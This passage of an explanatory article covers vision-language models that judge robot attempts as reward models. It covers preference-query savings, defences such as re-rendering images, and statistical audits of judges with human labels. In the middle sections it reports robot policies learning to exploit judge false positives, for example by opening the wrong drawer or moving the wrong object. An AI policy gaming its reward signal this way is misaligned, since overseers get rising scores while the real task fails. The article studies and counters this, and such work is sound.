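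On five simulated tasks with doors, drawers and windows, PrefVLM needed 1,000 human answers to match PEBBLE's performance with 2,000. After the model adapted to one task, 500 answers were enough for a related one, such as closing a drawer after learning to close a door. Results were worse when the pairs shown to people were chosen at random. Filtering without human answers hardly helped, because the reward model had learned from the same mistakes it was supposed to detect.

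With short clips, eliminating 1,000 human answers saves only a little over an hour of human time. It would save far more with recordings of whole attempts at a long task, but no one has shown that the method works on those.

*SPEAR* (2026) chooses pairs of attempts by nearly the opposite rule. It predicts which pairs a vision-language model can tell apart and asks the model only about those. This avoids many wrong answers without using people's time, but it leaves the hard pairs unjudged. Two nearly equal attempts may differ in exactly the detail the policy still has to learn.

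### When the policy learns to exploit the judge

Training reinforces any behaviour that earns a high score, including behaviour that the judge scores wrongly. If one failure in a hundred gets a high score, further training can make that kind of failure common. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model without task-specific training often classified a nut as in place before it was. The policy trained on these rewards learned to trigger the false positives instead of learning the task.

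Models that judge robots often confuse one object with another. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was told to put an onion into a pot but moved an egg instead. The correct score was 1, but RoboReward 4B gave it a 4 and RoboReward 8B a 5. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave their Franka arm the highest score after it picked up the wrong object. The episode then ended as a success, and training reinforced the mistake.

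*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this error in more detail and found it in Robometer too. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. Before training, it succeeded in 17 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14 percent. Training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate to 27 percent, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures to 25 percent. Training with the simulator's true outcome raised success to 31 percent and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

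Neither of the usual checks would have caught this. The success rate was rising, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored the success higher in 85 percent of success-failure pairs. But most failures were easy to recognise because little happened in them. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

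A formula explains why both outcomes grew. When training maximises a score but is held close to the starting policy, the best possible result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and the remaining failures about 0.18. If β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, successes rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, close to what the researchers measured. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if the judge scores them below successes, because they only need to score higher than doing little, which is what the robot did most of the time.

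Robometer's training included recordings paired with the wrong instruction, but recordings of two different tasks usually differ in much more than which drawer the robot opened. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Defences and their results

The defence that worked best leaves Robometer unchanged and uses the simulator to remove credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the software puts every object the instruction does not mention back in its original place, renders the final images again and has Robometer score these instead. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new images show that drawer closed, and the attempt gets a low score.

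The researchers then ran the trained policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward during training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical robot | Wrong drawer, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |
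| True outcome from the simulator | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

The contrast was even greater in a task of stacking a red cube on a block. With ordinary Robometer rewards and one arrangement of the cubes, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent. With re-rendered images, that share fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 percent.

Simpler defences failed. Training more gently only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures. Subtracting the score for the instruction "open the upper drawer" made the ranking worse, because Robometer barely distinguished the two instructions. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved also penalised successful attempts, because they often nudged the neighbouring drawers. A success detector trained for this one task on the simulator's labels worked, but a general-purpose judge is supposed to make such detectors unnecessary.

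Re-rendering is not possible for a robot that practises on a real table, but people can still test the judge before training begins. They let the starting policy make 120 to 512 attempts, label each one as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the judge's average scores for each group. In the drawer task, a wrong-object score above the overall average predicts that this failure will become more common during training. The test was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. A single training run took 5,040 attempts, so the test needs about a tenth as many, or fewer. However, it covers only the kinds of failure that people thought to label.

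### Checking a judge with a few human verdicts

People can also check a judge while it is in use. Suppose it passes 95 percent of 10,000 episodes. People review 200 of them, chosen at random, and find that the judge wrongly passed ten (5 percent) and wrongly failed two (1 percent). The estimate of the true success rate is then

95 − 5 + 1 = 91 percent

To work out the uncertainty, count each wrong pass as −1, each wrong failure as +1 and each correct verdict as 0. The average is −0.04, and the variance is

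0.05 + 0.01 − 0.04² = 0.0584

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.0584 / 199) = 0.034

The corrected success rate is therefore 91 percent, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. (Dividing by 199 instead of 200 is the usual adjustment when the variance is estimated from the sample.) The judge's figure of 95 percent lies outside this range, even though it is based on 50 times as many episodes.

The 200 human verdicts alone would have given a margin of 4.0 points, so for estimating the success rate, this judge helps only about as much as 80 extra human labels. A better judge that wrongly passed 0.5 percent and wrongly failed 0.5 percent would shrink the margin to 1.4 points, which would take about 1,600 human labels without a judge.

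The audit also indicates how useful the automatic labels are for training. If the audited sample is representative of all 10,000 episodes, the judge correctly failed 400, failed another 100 that were really successes, and passed 500 that were really failures. It therefore agrees with people 94 percent of the time but misses more than half of the failures. These estimates are rough because a random sample of 200 contains only about ten episodes that the judge failed.

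The audit sample has to be random. The doubtful cases that PrefVLM sends to people are useful for training, but they would make a judge look worse than it is. Auditors make mistakes too, and the audit will miss any they share with the judge.

An audit measures a judge's accuracy on one policy's behaviour, and training changes that behaviour. Suppose that after another week of training the judge's pass rate rises to 98 percent, but the share of passes that are wrong doubles to 10 percent because the policy has learned a behaviour that the judge wrongly passes. If the pass rate is still corrected with the first audit's error rates, the success rate appears to have risen from 91 to 94 percent, when it has really fallen to 89. Even a second audit of 200 episodes couldn't establish that two-point fall, because the difference between two such audits has a margin of error of more than five points.

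A model judge can also get worse without being exploited. In one PrefVLM experiment, researchers skipped the training that teaches the model to predict which action led from one image to the next. The policy improved at first and then declined. All the human answers had been about an early, clumsy policy, and the model could no longer judge the new behaviour well.

### Removing the bottleneck or moving it

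One argument that automatic judges remove the bottleneck is scale. The 96-robot fleet collected almost 10,000 episodes in a day. At five seconds per episode, a person would need about 14 hours to label them all, but only 17 minutes to audit 200. RoboReward and Robometer were both used to train physical robots in unfamiliar scenes without new labels, so the work of building a judge can be spread over many tasks and owners. The lowest error reported on RoboReward's benchmark fell from 0.665 to 0.40 between January and October 2026. Imperfect judges can also be useful. Despite RoboReward's mistakes, a robot trained with it improved from 10 to 80 percent success at opening a drawer. VLAC-CUT more than doubled the average gain from each set of corrections, even though it recognised failed endings only moderately well.

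On the other view, people still do the work, but at different stages. RoboReward depends on human scores from RoboArena and a human-verified benchmark. VLAC-CUT needed hundreds of thousands of progress labels, and PrefVLM's filter was ineffective until people answered some questions. Someone also has to anticipate failures that a policy might exploit, such as using the wrong drawer, which takes more skill than labeling an episode a success. Audits have to continue for as long as the policy changes. If a fleet's operators audit 200 episodes after every update and update the policy every 200 episodes, they save no labels.

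Auditing is even harder when robots are reliable. At a success rate of 99.9 percent, a random audit of 200 episodes will usually contain no failures, so it can't show whether the judge would recognise one. Finding 20 failures this way takes about 20,000 human verdicts. Customer complaints and emergency stops would reveal some failures sooner, but not the ones nobody notices.

The first view is more convincing when a policy still fails often at a task with an obvious result. A few hundred human verdicts can then check thousands of automatic ones, and the remaining human work is mostly resets. The second view is stronger when a policy is nearly reliable, because failures are rare and the judges are worst at recognising them. The 2026 survey of reward models describes current judges as unready for continuous monitoring. It recommends judges that withdraw credit when a robot undoes its own work,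 check requirements that movement doesn't reveal, and give no verdict when the camera doesn't capture the decisive detail. A person would then judge the episodes left without a verdict.
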